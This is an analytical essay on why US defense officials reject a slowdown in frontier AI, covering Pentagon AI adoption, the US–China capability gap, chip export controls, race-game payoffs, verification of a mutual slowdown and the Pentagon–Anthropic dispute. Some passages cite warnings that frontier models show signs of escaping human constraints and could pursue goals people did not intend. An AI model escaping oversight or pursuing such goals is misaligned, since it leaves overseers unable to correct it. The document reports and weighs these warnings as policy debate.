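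Leadership turnover also contributes to slow adoption. Hicks and Sherman complain that Pentagon leaders seldom stay long enough to see a program through its first full cycle. The person who made a promise has often left by the time a service has to give something up to keep it.

This answer deserves suspicion because it can explain both speed and delay. It is useful only if it predicts which kinds of AI the services will adopt quickly. It implies that AI should spread fast where no established group loses by it, and slowly where it would replace a group's main equipment.

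Horowitz's theory predicts nearly the same pattern without assuming that anyone is selfish. Replacing helicopters with drones threatens pilots, but it also takes a lot of reorganizing.

A Navy program helps separate the effect of self-interest from the difficulty of reorganizing. The Navy had planned a drone that would fly from aircraft carriers to scout and attack targets. It then lowered its requirements, and the project eventually became a tanker that refuels other aircraft. Both drones required the Navy to learn to operate an uncrewed aircraft from a crowded carrier deck, so much of the reorganization was the same. But the attack drone would have competed with fighter pilots, while the tanker helps them fly farther. This suggests that self-interest mattered, though a tanker may also have been cheaper and easier to build. Hicks and Sherman, who saw some of these decisions firsthand, report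 that people generally blamed cultural resistance for the change, but they allow that the Navy may have chosen wisely.

### Chatbots, missed deadlines and a moved office

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site, is a good test because the services can adopt a chatbot without giving up helicopters. As expected, it spread quickly. Users had mixed reactions at first, but by April 2026 all the services had made it their preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Department of War (2026) counted more than 1.6 million users in the first six months. By the end of August, the site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, Fortune (2026) reported.

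The number of people who have ever used GenAI.mil is a poor measure of how much they use it. In May, the site had 1.3 million users and had processed 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That is about 44 prompts per user in five months. Many people had joined recently, but someone who relied on a chatbot at work could easily send that many in a couple of weeks.

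Use seems to have grown more serious since then. Graham's September figure of 2 million users covered a single week, and *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported a large group of heavy users. Some of the September visitors may just have been curious, because the Pentagon had recently added ChatGPT and Grok to the site. Officials also have a reason to want high numbers, since Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum made usage a measure of success. Given the Army's decade of praise for the Shadow, it would be more useful to know what work the chatbots have improved.

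Even this favored project didn't always move as fast as Hegseth wanted. ChatGPT joined the site on August 31 only after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Hegseth's target was to install new models within 30 days of their release, although bringing in a new supplier takes longer than updating a model already on the site.

The department also missed the July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of Hegseth's main AI projects, although GenAI.mil was already running, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026) in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. By August 18 it had said nothing publicly about the projects' status. Resistance from pilots and ship captains probably doesn't explain the delay, because each project had its own leader with strong reasons to finish on time.

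Kane and Chaudhry attribute the department's problems to a lack of capacity. It has too few machine learning engineers, and a new one can wait most of a year for a security clearance. Approving a system for use on a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while frontier models change every few months. The department's Barrier Removal Board can waive rules, but it can't fix the shortage of engineers. Kane and Chaudhry want faster security approvals, along with independent tests of whether the models work, even though Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

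The Pentagon's treatment of CDAO, its AI office, is harder to interpret. In August 2025 officials moved it from the department's top leadership into the research and engineering office, which Emil Michael runs. In a CFR commentary, Horowitz and Radha Plumb, a former head of CDAO, called the move a demotion. They warned that it would signal to the military that AI wasn't ready for use and would add bureaucracy, even though officials had promised a "uniform, AI-first push" without extra layers of review.

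Plumb and Horowitz seem to have been too pessimistic. GenAI.mil opened four months after the move, and CDAO later took over Maven. According to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), CDAO also set up a task force to spread the chatbots, which has worked with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. Everyone in this dispute took the position their job would predict. A former head of CDAO defended its independence, and the officials who had gained control of it praised the new arrangement. But both sides wanted faster adoption and disagreed only about who should be in charge of it.

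### Slow adoption and the frontier

The services' slow adoption of AI shows that the military doesn't always want more of it. It doesn't show that anyone in the services wants OpenAI or Google to train new models more slowly. A helicopter pilot who worries about drones has little reason to care about the next chatbot, because the drones that might replace her mostly use smaller and older kinds of AI. The officials who have publicly rejected a slowdown are mostly political appointees and the heads of technology offices, who wouldn't have to give up equipment such as helicopters.

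Slow adoption weakens one practical argument against a pause. If the Pentagon takes months to install a model, a six-month pause at the labs would have little effect on most of its offices at first. They could spend the time testing existing models and learning to use them. Plumb and Horowitz wrote that the real AI race with China "is about adoption". If they are right, most of the Pentagon has more to gain from using today's models well than from getting the next one a few months sooner. The NSA is an exception because it can use a better model almost immediately.

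An official could also see slow adoption as a reason to oppose a slowdown in American AI development. Suppose the US military needs two years to put a new model to use and China's military needs one. American labs would then have to stay a year ahead just to keep the two militaries even, and the United States would lose that lead if it alone slowed down.

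## How strong is the strategic case about China?

Whether a slowdown would cost the United States its lead depends on China as well as on the Pentagon. Spelled out in full, the officials' case goes roughly like this:

1. AI will matter greatly to military and intelligence power.
2. China is close behind the United States and is trying to take the lead.
3. China would not slow down if the United States did.
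4. Falling behind China would be worse than the risks of going fast.
5. So the United States should not slow down.

There is good evidence that AI matters and that China wants to lead, but much less evidence about how China would respond to a slowdown. Officials have mostly asserted that falling behind would be worse than an AI disaster, without comparing the two.

### How much does AI matter?

In March 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate. According to her prepared remarks in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), AI could help design weapons, had influenced targeting in recent conflicts and would probably speed up cyber threats. The air campaign against Iran, then under way, supports her point about targeting.

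Gabbard's example of a cyber threat was an August 2025 operation in which hackers used an AI tool to extort governments, hospitals and religious institutions. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but Gabbard blamed only "cyber actors" in her prepared text. She may have said more when she spoke. As written, the example is evidence that AI helps hackers, but not about China.

So officials' claim that AI matters to military power is well supported, but it doesn't follow that a lead of a few months in frontier AI matters much. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues, as Plumb and Horowitz did, that fast adoption matters more than having the best model. Hacking is the main exception, because whoever has the better model may find a software flaw first.

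### How close is China?

Gabbard told the senators that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, which matches China's own published plans. According to the assessment's text, as quoted by Defense One, China is driving AI adoption "at scale" with its large pool of talent, its data, government funding and foreign partnerships. In 2024, some China hawks made the stronger claim that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI.

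The agencies are not at the hawkish end of the Washington debate either. An article in The National Interest (2026) argues that the assessment underestimates America's adversaries and is too noncommittal about the most pressing threats, such as cyber operations already in progress.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

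| Estimate | Date | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, model performance | Average over the previous year | 10% to 15% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| US and British government test of hacking ability | July 2026 | 32.2% for China's Kimi K3, 76.2% on average for top US models |
| China Daily, model performance | October 2026 | About 3% |
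| Tom's Hardware, a forecast | November 2026 | Up to nine months |

The Bloomberg Intelligence figures come from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It also reports that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which an AI writes software with little supervision. The October figure comes from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper that has reason to report a small gap. However, the figure continues a trend Bloomberg's analysts had already found.

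A percentage gap in test scores is hard to convert into time. Suppose the best American model solves 90 of 100 test problems and the best Chinese model solves 87. The Chinese model is three months behind if models improve by 12 problems a year, but a year behind if they improve by only three because few solvable problems are left.

Harder or more specialized tests can also show a gap that general rankings miss, and hacking is the best example. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents findings from a British and an American government testing body. One part measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored less than half as high overall as the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The assessment was preliminary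 and tested only one Chinese model, but it showed a large American lead in the skill for which the NSA most needs frontier AI. It came out on the same day as the Bloomberg report that put the general gap at 6%.

Officials who call China a close competitor are therefore right about the general ability of its AI models, but they are probably exaggerating if they mean hacking. All of these estimates leave out any models that labs in either country have kept secret.

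### The chip gap and the November 2026 rule

American labs owe much of their lead to chips. Bloomberg's analysts say these labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms build leaner models and may give up some performance. US law has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere.

McQue's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes a new rule meant to close this loophole, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a parent company there. The government also fears that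 chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand will be diverted, so exporters need a license to ship advanced chips to those countries, with exceptions for some American-owned buyers.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls this the most serious effort so far but thinks it leaves significant loopholes.

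The demand for rented American chips is decent evidence that Chinese labs don't have enough good chips of their own. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects the controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one) to widen the gap to as much as nine months.

The United States can protect its lead by holding China back as well as by going faster itself, which matters for the case against slowing down. If American labs were nine months ahead and paused for six months while China continued at the same pace, they would still be three months ahead. If they were only three months ahead, the same pause would leave them three months behind. An official who warns that a pause would give China the lead is therefore claiming that the lead is shorter than the pause, and public estimates of the lead vary too widely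 to settle whether it is.

Export controls have a cost too. They make China less willing to cooperate, and a mutual slowdown would need its cooperation.

### What China's military is buying

The best public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices using keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand.

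The PLA awarded contracts to 1,560 organizations. Of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies had started after 2010. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were established state-owned companies and military research institutes.

The PLA also bought more. It published 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%.

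The sums were small, though. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. The Pentagon's four agreements with frontier AI companies in 2025 were worth up to $800 million. The comparison is lopsided because the Chinese figure leaves out classified contracts, which may include the most important ones. McFaul and colleagues warn that their data almost certainly understate what the PLA buys, but they also counted many things as AI-related that have little to do with frontier models, including logistics systems and virtual reality.

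Another Georgetown publication, CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, examines what the PLA asked companies to build. The requests are explicit about space, cyber and psychological warfare. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting.

Officials are right that China's military wants AI and is drawing on civilian companies to get it. The contracts are weak evidence that the PLA is ahead or that its plans depend on having the world's best model. They also predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

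Some of the PLA's projects resemble American ones, such as the Replicator drone initiative. In The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the Georgetown researchers describe a cycle in which Washington and Beijing keep escalating in response to each other. If they are right, the Chinese effort that American officials cite as a reason to speed up is partly a response to American speed.

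### Would China keep going?

Nobody knows how China would react to an American slowdown, because there has never been one. Statements by Chinese leaders and companies give some support to both sides.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社), *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), adds that a horse without reins could turn wild. It calls for stronger safeguards against loss of control but also says speed is necessary for development.

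The most striking Chinese warning came in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

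However, the essay does not call for a slowdown. It proposes setting safety red lines while leaving industry room to innovate, and it blames unnamed countries' export controls for destroying the trust that joint work on military AI would need. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings and disaster relief, and working up to harder ones. A country that followed this advice would be unlikely to open its biggest data centers to foreign inspectors soon.

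Chinese companies aren't slowing down either. jacquesthibs reports that their leaders now talk openly about recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, and that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". In 2024 there was little public evidence that anyone in China was racing toward AGI, but by late 2026 there was some evidence that companies were. The government may not share their ambitions.

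The Chinese government has at least planned for the danger of AI escaping human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers preparing for some of the same risks that American researchers warn about. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that a government safety framework also warns that AI may start speeding up its own progress. Thorbecke thinks both countries should slow down and let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

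Diplomacy has moved a little. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, officials were reportedly preparing a dialogue on AI risk but hadn't settled who would take part or what they would discuss, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). In *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, Palmer (2026) expected little cooperation because the two leaders have fundamentally different ideas about AI and how to regulate it. Then, on November 20, the day after another meeting with Xi, Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting is short and adds little. The two governments have not announced a slowdown, but Palmer's forecast looks slightly too pessimistic.

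China would probably not stop developing AI if the United States stopped alone, because it would have a chance to catch up and might suspect that the American pause was a trick. An American slowdown could still slow China somewhat, since Chinese labs that distill American models would have fewer new ones to learn from.

If both countries slowed down equally, the United States would stay ahead, so China might refuse a mutual slowdown or ask for looser chip controls in return. For the same reason, American officials should find a mutual slowdown more attractive than their talk of disarmament suggests.

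### Is falling behind worse than the risks of speed?

The whole case depends on comparing the danger of falling behind China with the danger of losing control of AI, and this comparison has the least evidence behind it. Gabbard, the leader of the intelligence agencies, told the Senate that it was critical for humans to remain in control of AI and of machines that might act against Americans' interests on their own. She also said that using AI on a large scale would bring risks even if China overtook the United States. She recognized both dangers but did not rank them in these remarks. Her agencies mostly study foreign threats, so they would not normally assess whether an American company might lose control of its own model.

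The harm from falling behind depends on how long the gap lasts. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thinks a lost lead would be very hard to recover. China's recent record is evidence against that view. Its models were 10% to 15% behind on average, and their makers cut the gap to 6% while short of chips. If China can catch up like that, the United States probably could too. It would also have some advantages, including more chips and free access to many of China's best models, which anyone can download.

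Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of improving AI, could change this. A three-month lead might then grow instead of shrinking, and the leader might also stop sharing its models. This possibility is the best reason to fear falling behind, but it is also one of the best reasons to fear going fast, because people would have less time to notice and correct a model that had developed the wrong goals. An official who cites it as a reason to race has to account for that risk too.

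### The race as a game

A simple game shows how these judgments fit together. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or slow down. A country gains 10 points if it is ahead, loses 10 if it is behind, and gets 0 if the two are level. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100. The chance of a catastrophe is 20% if both race and 5% if neither does. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

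If both countries race, neither gets ahead, and each expects to lose 20% of 100, for a payoff of −20. If both slow down, each gets −5. If only one races, its payoff is 10 minus the expected loss from a catastrophe, and the other country's payoff is −10 minus the same loss.

Suppose first that the risk is 12% when one country races alone. In each cell, the American payoff comes first.

| Risk of 12% if one races alone | China slows down | China races |
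|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | −5, −5 | −22, −2 |
| **US races** | −2, −22 | −20, −20 |

If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of −2 by racing and −5 by slowing down. If China races, the United States gets −20 by racing and −22 by slowing down. Racing is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and get −20, although both would prefer the −5 they would get by slowing down together.

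Now suppose that one country racing alone creates a risk of 18%.

| Risk of 18% if one races alone | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows down** | −5, −5 | −28, −8 |
| **US races** | −8, −28 | −20, −20 |

If China slows down, the United States now does better by slowing down too, because it gets −5 instead of −8. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it. But if China races, the United States should still race, so a race is also stable. With these payoffs, the United States should slow down if it thinks the chance of China racing is below about 27%.

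The change comes at 15%, where racing alone and mutual restraint are equally good. Whether the actual risk is above or below 15% depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mostly from rivals skipping tests to beat each other, a country racing alone has time to be careful, and the risk may be fairly low. If powerful AI is dangerous even without a rival, one country racing alone may be almost as dangerous as two.

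In both versions, the United States does worse by slowing down alone than by racing against China. So within this game, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, is right to reject a unilateral slowdown. But in the 12% version, the difference is only 2 points. If a country lost only 5 points by being behind, not 10, slowing down alone would score −17, and the United States should do it even if China kept racing. The case against a unilateral slowdown therefore depends on how much a country would actually lose by being behind.

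The game also makes it harder to read China's intentions from its behavior. In the 12% version, a country that badly wants a mutual slowdown will race until it gets one. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both countries keep racing to build more powerful models even as they express concern about them. Two governments would behave this way if neither wanted a slowdown, or if both wanted one but neither trusted the other.

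### Could a mutual slowdown be verified?

Stanley's objection to "unilateral disarmament" doesn't apply if both countries slow down and check on each other. That could work only if each could catch the other cheating.

Suppose the two countries agree to slow down in the 12% version. A country that cheats in secret gets −2 instead of −5. If the other country catches it immediately and starts racing again, both get −20. Let v be the chance of getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay when:

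−2(1 − v) − 20v < −5

This means the chance of catching a side that cheats, v, must be greater than one in six (about 17%), so even mediocre inspections could be enough. But the calculation assumes that the cheating side gains nothing before it is caught. If it kept its lead after the race resumed, its payoff would be −10 instead of −20, and the chance of catching it would have to be above about 38%. Inspections are therefore much less useful if they discover cheating late.

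Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that the largest data centers are hard to hide from satellites. Thorbecke cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, but inspectors would only need to watch the few developers with enough computing power to reach the frontier.

It is much harder to know what the chips are doing. From outside, a data center training a new model can look much like one running existing models for customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the buildings, the chips or records of their use, and each government would worry that the inspectors were spies. Labs are also learning to do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power might constrain China's lean developers less than their American rivals.

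The difficulty of tracking remote access to chips suggests that a slowdown would be hard to verify. McQue reports that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies access to American chips. If the United States has trouble finding out who rents its own chips in a friendly country, it would have more trouble checking what Chinese engineers do with Chinese chips in China. But the November rule gives the US government a reason to learn who uses large data centers abroad, which would also help it monitor a slowdown.

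Agreements without good inspections can fail badly. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program.

### The officials' best reply

A defender of the officials' position could accept all of this and still oppose a slowdown now, because no system exists to verify one. Until there is such a system, asking American labs to slow down means in practice asking them to do it alone, even if the hope is that China will follow later.

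Cheating on an agreement would also be easier for China. An American lab that secretly broke one would have to hide it from employees, reporters, Congress and the courts. The Chinese government has much more control over what its companies and newspapers reveal. Even with the same rules and inspections, an agreement might therefore constrain the United States more than China.

The United States may also need its lead to get any agreement. China has more reason to accept inspections if it expects to lose the race than if the United States has already slowed down. Talks could take a long time. 青原 complains in a *Qiushi* essay that countries often need years to agree on a single technical standard, while models change far faster.

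The strategic case about China is a strong argument against slowing down first and hoping that China follows. It is a much weaker argument against negotiating, and no argument against a mutual slowdown with inspections that work. Officials who rely on it should be able to say what kind of inspections they would accept. American negotiators had to answer the same question about nuclear tests in 1963. The treaty they agreed to banned only the kinds of test that each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the American and Soviet governments couldn't agree on inspections.

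## Which explanation fits the record best?

The strategic argument against slowing down unilaterally is strong, but officials may oppose it for other reasons. The best way to tell is to look at cases where the explanations predict different behavior, and no single explanation fits them all. Fear of China fits the refusal to slow down unilaterally fairly well. A desire for control better fits the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and the president's orders explain why so many other agencies joined in.

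### Why it is hard to tell

An official may believe China is dangerous and also work for an office that gets more money when Congress believes it. Either motive would lead her to give the same speech.

Such speeches are weak evidence of motive. Suppose an official is equally likely to be motivated by her agency's interest or by her judgment about China, and that officials with the first motive would reject a slowdown 95% of the time and officials with the second 90% of the time. If she rejects a slowdown, the chance that she is acting on her agency's interest rises from 50% to only 51%. A hundred similar speeches would add little, because officials repeat each other's lines.

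If officials would make a particular decision 60% of the time under the first motive and 20% of the time under the second, seeing them make it would raise the probability of the first motive from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one unusual decision can be better evidence than years of speeches.

Officials' sincerity doesn't settle the question either. An agency that studies China tends to hire people who worry about China, and then gives them alarming reports to read for years. They could all believe what they say even if the agency's interests had shaped those beliefs.

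Finding a motive doesn't show that a belief is false. A fire chief who asks for another truck may want a bigger department, but the town may still need the truck. Even if incentives fully explain why officials reject a slowdown, the officials could still be right.

### A third explanation

Political leaders may also have chosen the policy and told officials to defend it. Krasner made a similar argument against Allison. This does not explain why the president chose the policy, and he may have his own incentives and strategic judgments.

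| What happens | If agency interest drives officials | If strategic judgment does | If they follow orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official leaves office | She may soften, unless her new job also depends on AI | She keeps her view | She may say something quite different |
| Agencies have different missions | They disagree | They mostly agree | They agree in public |
| The evidence changes | They respond mainly if it affects their own work | They adjust their position | They wait for the president to move |
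| The president changes policy | They resist or ask for exceptions | They argue, using evidence | They switch quickly |

### Officials who have left

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely, and until the public strongly supported building it. The signers included Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Presidents Bush and Obama, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser.

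Neither Mullen nor Rice had an obvious financial reason to sign. Mullen has served on General Motors' board and Rice on Netflix's, and neither company sells frontier models to the Pentagon. But both had left their national security jobs years before ChatGPT came out, so their signatures don't show that leaving changed their minds. Nobody knows what they would have said about superintelligence while serving. They are also just two of a very large number of former officials.

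Comparing what the same person said before and after leaving is more useful. Radha Plumb promoted fast adoption as head of CDAO and kept doing so after she left. Her case suggests that officials can keep these views after leaving the job, which counts against the idea that they only repeat what their bosses want to hear. It counts less against the incentive explanation, because someone who has spent years believing that her agency's work is vital won't stop believing it when she leaves.

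Former officials have criticized the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic more openly. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, and retired Air Force, Army and Navy leaders signed a letter saying the decision "sets a dangerous precedent", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Brad Carson, a former undersecretary of the Army, told Gizmodo much the same, though he now runs an AI policy advocacy group.

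The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists one brief for Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from former national security officials. The Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) quotes the second group as calling the designation "punishment, not agency process".

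The people who signed the letter objected to how the Pentagon had treated an American company, not to fast adoption, and some may already have disliked the administration. Serving officials could hardly have signed it, so their silence is poor evidence of what they thought.

### Agencies, experts and other governments

Agencies' positions on access to AI models closely follow their missions. The Pentagon's leaders wanted to get rid of Anthropic, while senior NSA officials argued for keeping Mythos.

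There is less evidence to compare on a slowdown. The officials who rejected one most clearly (Sherman, Stanley and Air Force Secretary Meink) all worked for the Pentagon, and intelligence chiefs have said much less about it. A clear statement from the State Department, whose diplomats would negotiate a mutual slowdown, would be a better test of the explanations than another refusal from the Pentagon.

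Many people who know AI well disagree with the Pentagon. More than 1,300 AI workers have called for slower development, according to ChinaTechNews. Many of them would probably lose money if their companies slowed down, so self-interest doesn't explain their view very well. But AI researchers and Pentagon officials also see different evidence. Researchers watch models misbehave in tests but don't usually read secret reports on China's military, while most Pentagon officials read those reports but don't usually watch the tests. Schub found a similar division between diplomats and defense officials during the Cold War. The disagreement therefore doesn't show which group is biased.

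Most European governments have less to gain from fast progress in frontier AI, since nearly all the leading labs are American or Chinese. In 2024 the European Union adopted its AI Act, which requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models. But it exempted AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. European governments were willing to limit companies but not their own armed forces. The exemption fits both Halperin's view that security agencies guard their autonomy and a simple belief that armies need more freedom than companies do.

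Europe's example doesn't show that American officials would accept limits on frontier labs if those officials had less at stake. The EU's AI law doesn't order anyone to slow down, and European countries rely on American protection, so they can worry less about a military race with China.

### Has new evidence changed officials' minds?

If officials reject a slowdown because of the evidence, their position should change at least a little when the evidence changes. Much changed between May 2023 and September 2026. China's models came closer to American ones in general ability, while a government test showed a wide American lead in hacking. The heads of several leading labs asked for slower development, and some Chinese officials privately raised the idea of arms control. Yet Stanley's answer in 2026 was almost the same as Sherman's in 2023.

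There is a reasonable defense of this. None of these changes gave the United States a way to check whether China was keeping to an agreement, so the argument against slowing down unilaterally still held. The size of the U.S. lead matters too. ChinaTechNews reports that people in the Trump administration believe it is roughly six months and answer calls for a slowdown by asking, "What about China?" By that estimate, a six-month pause like the one proposed in 2023 would use up the lead.

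Officials can make the China argument fit almost any evidence. If the lead is short, they can say the country shouldn't risk a pause, and if it is long, they can say the country shouldn't waste it. An official who is really weighing the evidence should be able to say what would change her mind.

A survey could test this more directly. Researchers could ask several hundred security officials whether the United States should agree with China to slow down frontier AI, after telling a random half of them to assume that inspectors would reliably catch any cheating. Under that assumption, officials who mainly worry about China should be much more willing to support an agreement. If they were just as opposed, that would seriously weaken the strategic explanation. The researchers could also tell some officials that their own agency would run the inspections, to see how much a new mission affects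 their answers.

The survey would have to be anonymous, since Hegseth has threatened people who "block this progress". Nobody seems to have published such a survey, and polls of the public or of AI researchers are a poor substitute.

### The break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is better evidence than most speeches because officials had to choose between things they wanted. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic.

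Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for offensive hacking and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's chatbot site, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei also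 offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier.

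At 3:47 that afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company.

#### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael gave the official reasons in a four-page memo on March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, that the company had asked for "an approval role" in military operations, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

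Michael has since explained his position more plainly in an interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a post on a sympathetic military blog. He compared Claude to a plane and argued that Boeing doesn't tell the Pentagon where to fly, so an AI company shouldn't tell it how to use a model. He also recalled asking Anthropic what the military should do if a Chinese hypersonic missile were two minutes away and it needed AI to shoot it down. By his account, Anthropic answered that the military should call the company.

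Michael acknowledges that Anthropic denies this. But he had told the court something similar in March, when he described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call in real time for permission to make an exception.

In September he told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading company can change from month to month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

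A commander can't phone a company during a missile attack, and a contract that required it would be dangerous. The comparison with Boeing is a weaker argument, because aircraft makers do tell pilots how fast and how high a plane can safely fly, and Amodei's doubts about autonomous weapons were of this kind. The comparison fits his objection to mass surveillance better, since that was more about what the customer would use the technology for than about what it could safely do.

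The sabotage claim had the least support. Lin found that Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a model once it is running on military systems. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. It is also hard to believe that Michael expected Anthropic to sabotage a war, because on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, he emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

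#### The courts disagree

Lin temporarily blocked the ban in March, CBS News reported. On August 27 she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. She said the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not punish Anthropic.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and that case went to a federal appeals court in Washington. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

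The majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The judges were deciding whether he had acted lawfully, so their ruling doesn't show that the danger was large or that it was his main motive.

#### Control over capability

The two restrictions would hardly have limited the Pentagon in the short run, since it had said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. To get rid of the restrictions, it gave up the only frontier models on its classified networks one day before the war with Iran began. In mid-March, Stanley said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use in that war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic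 Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

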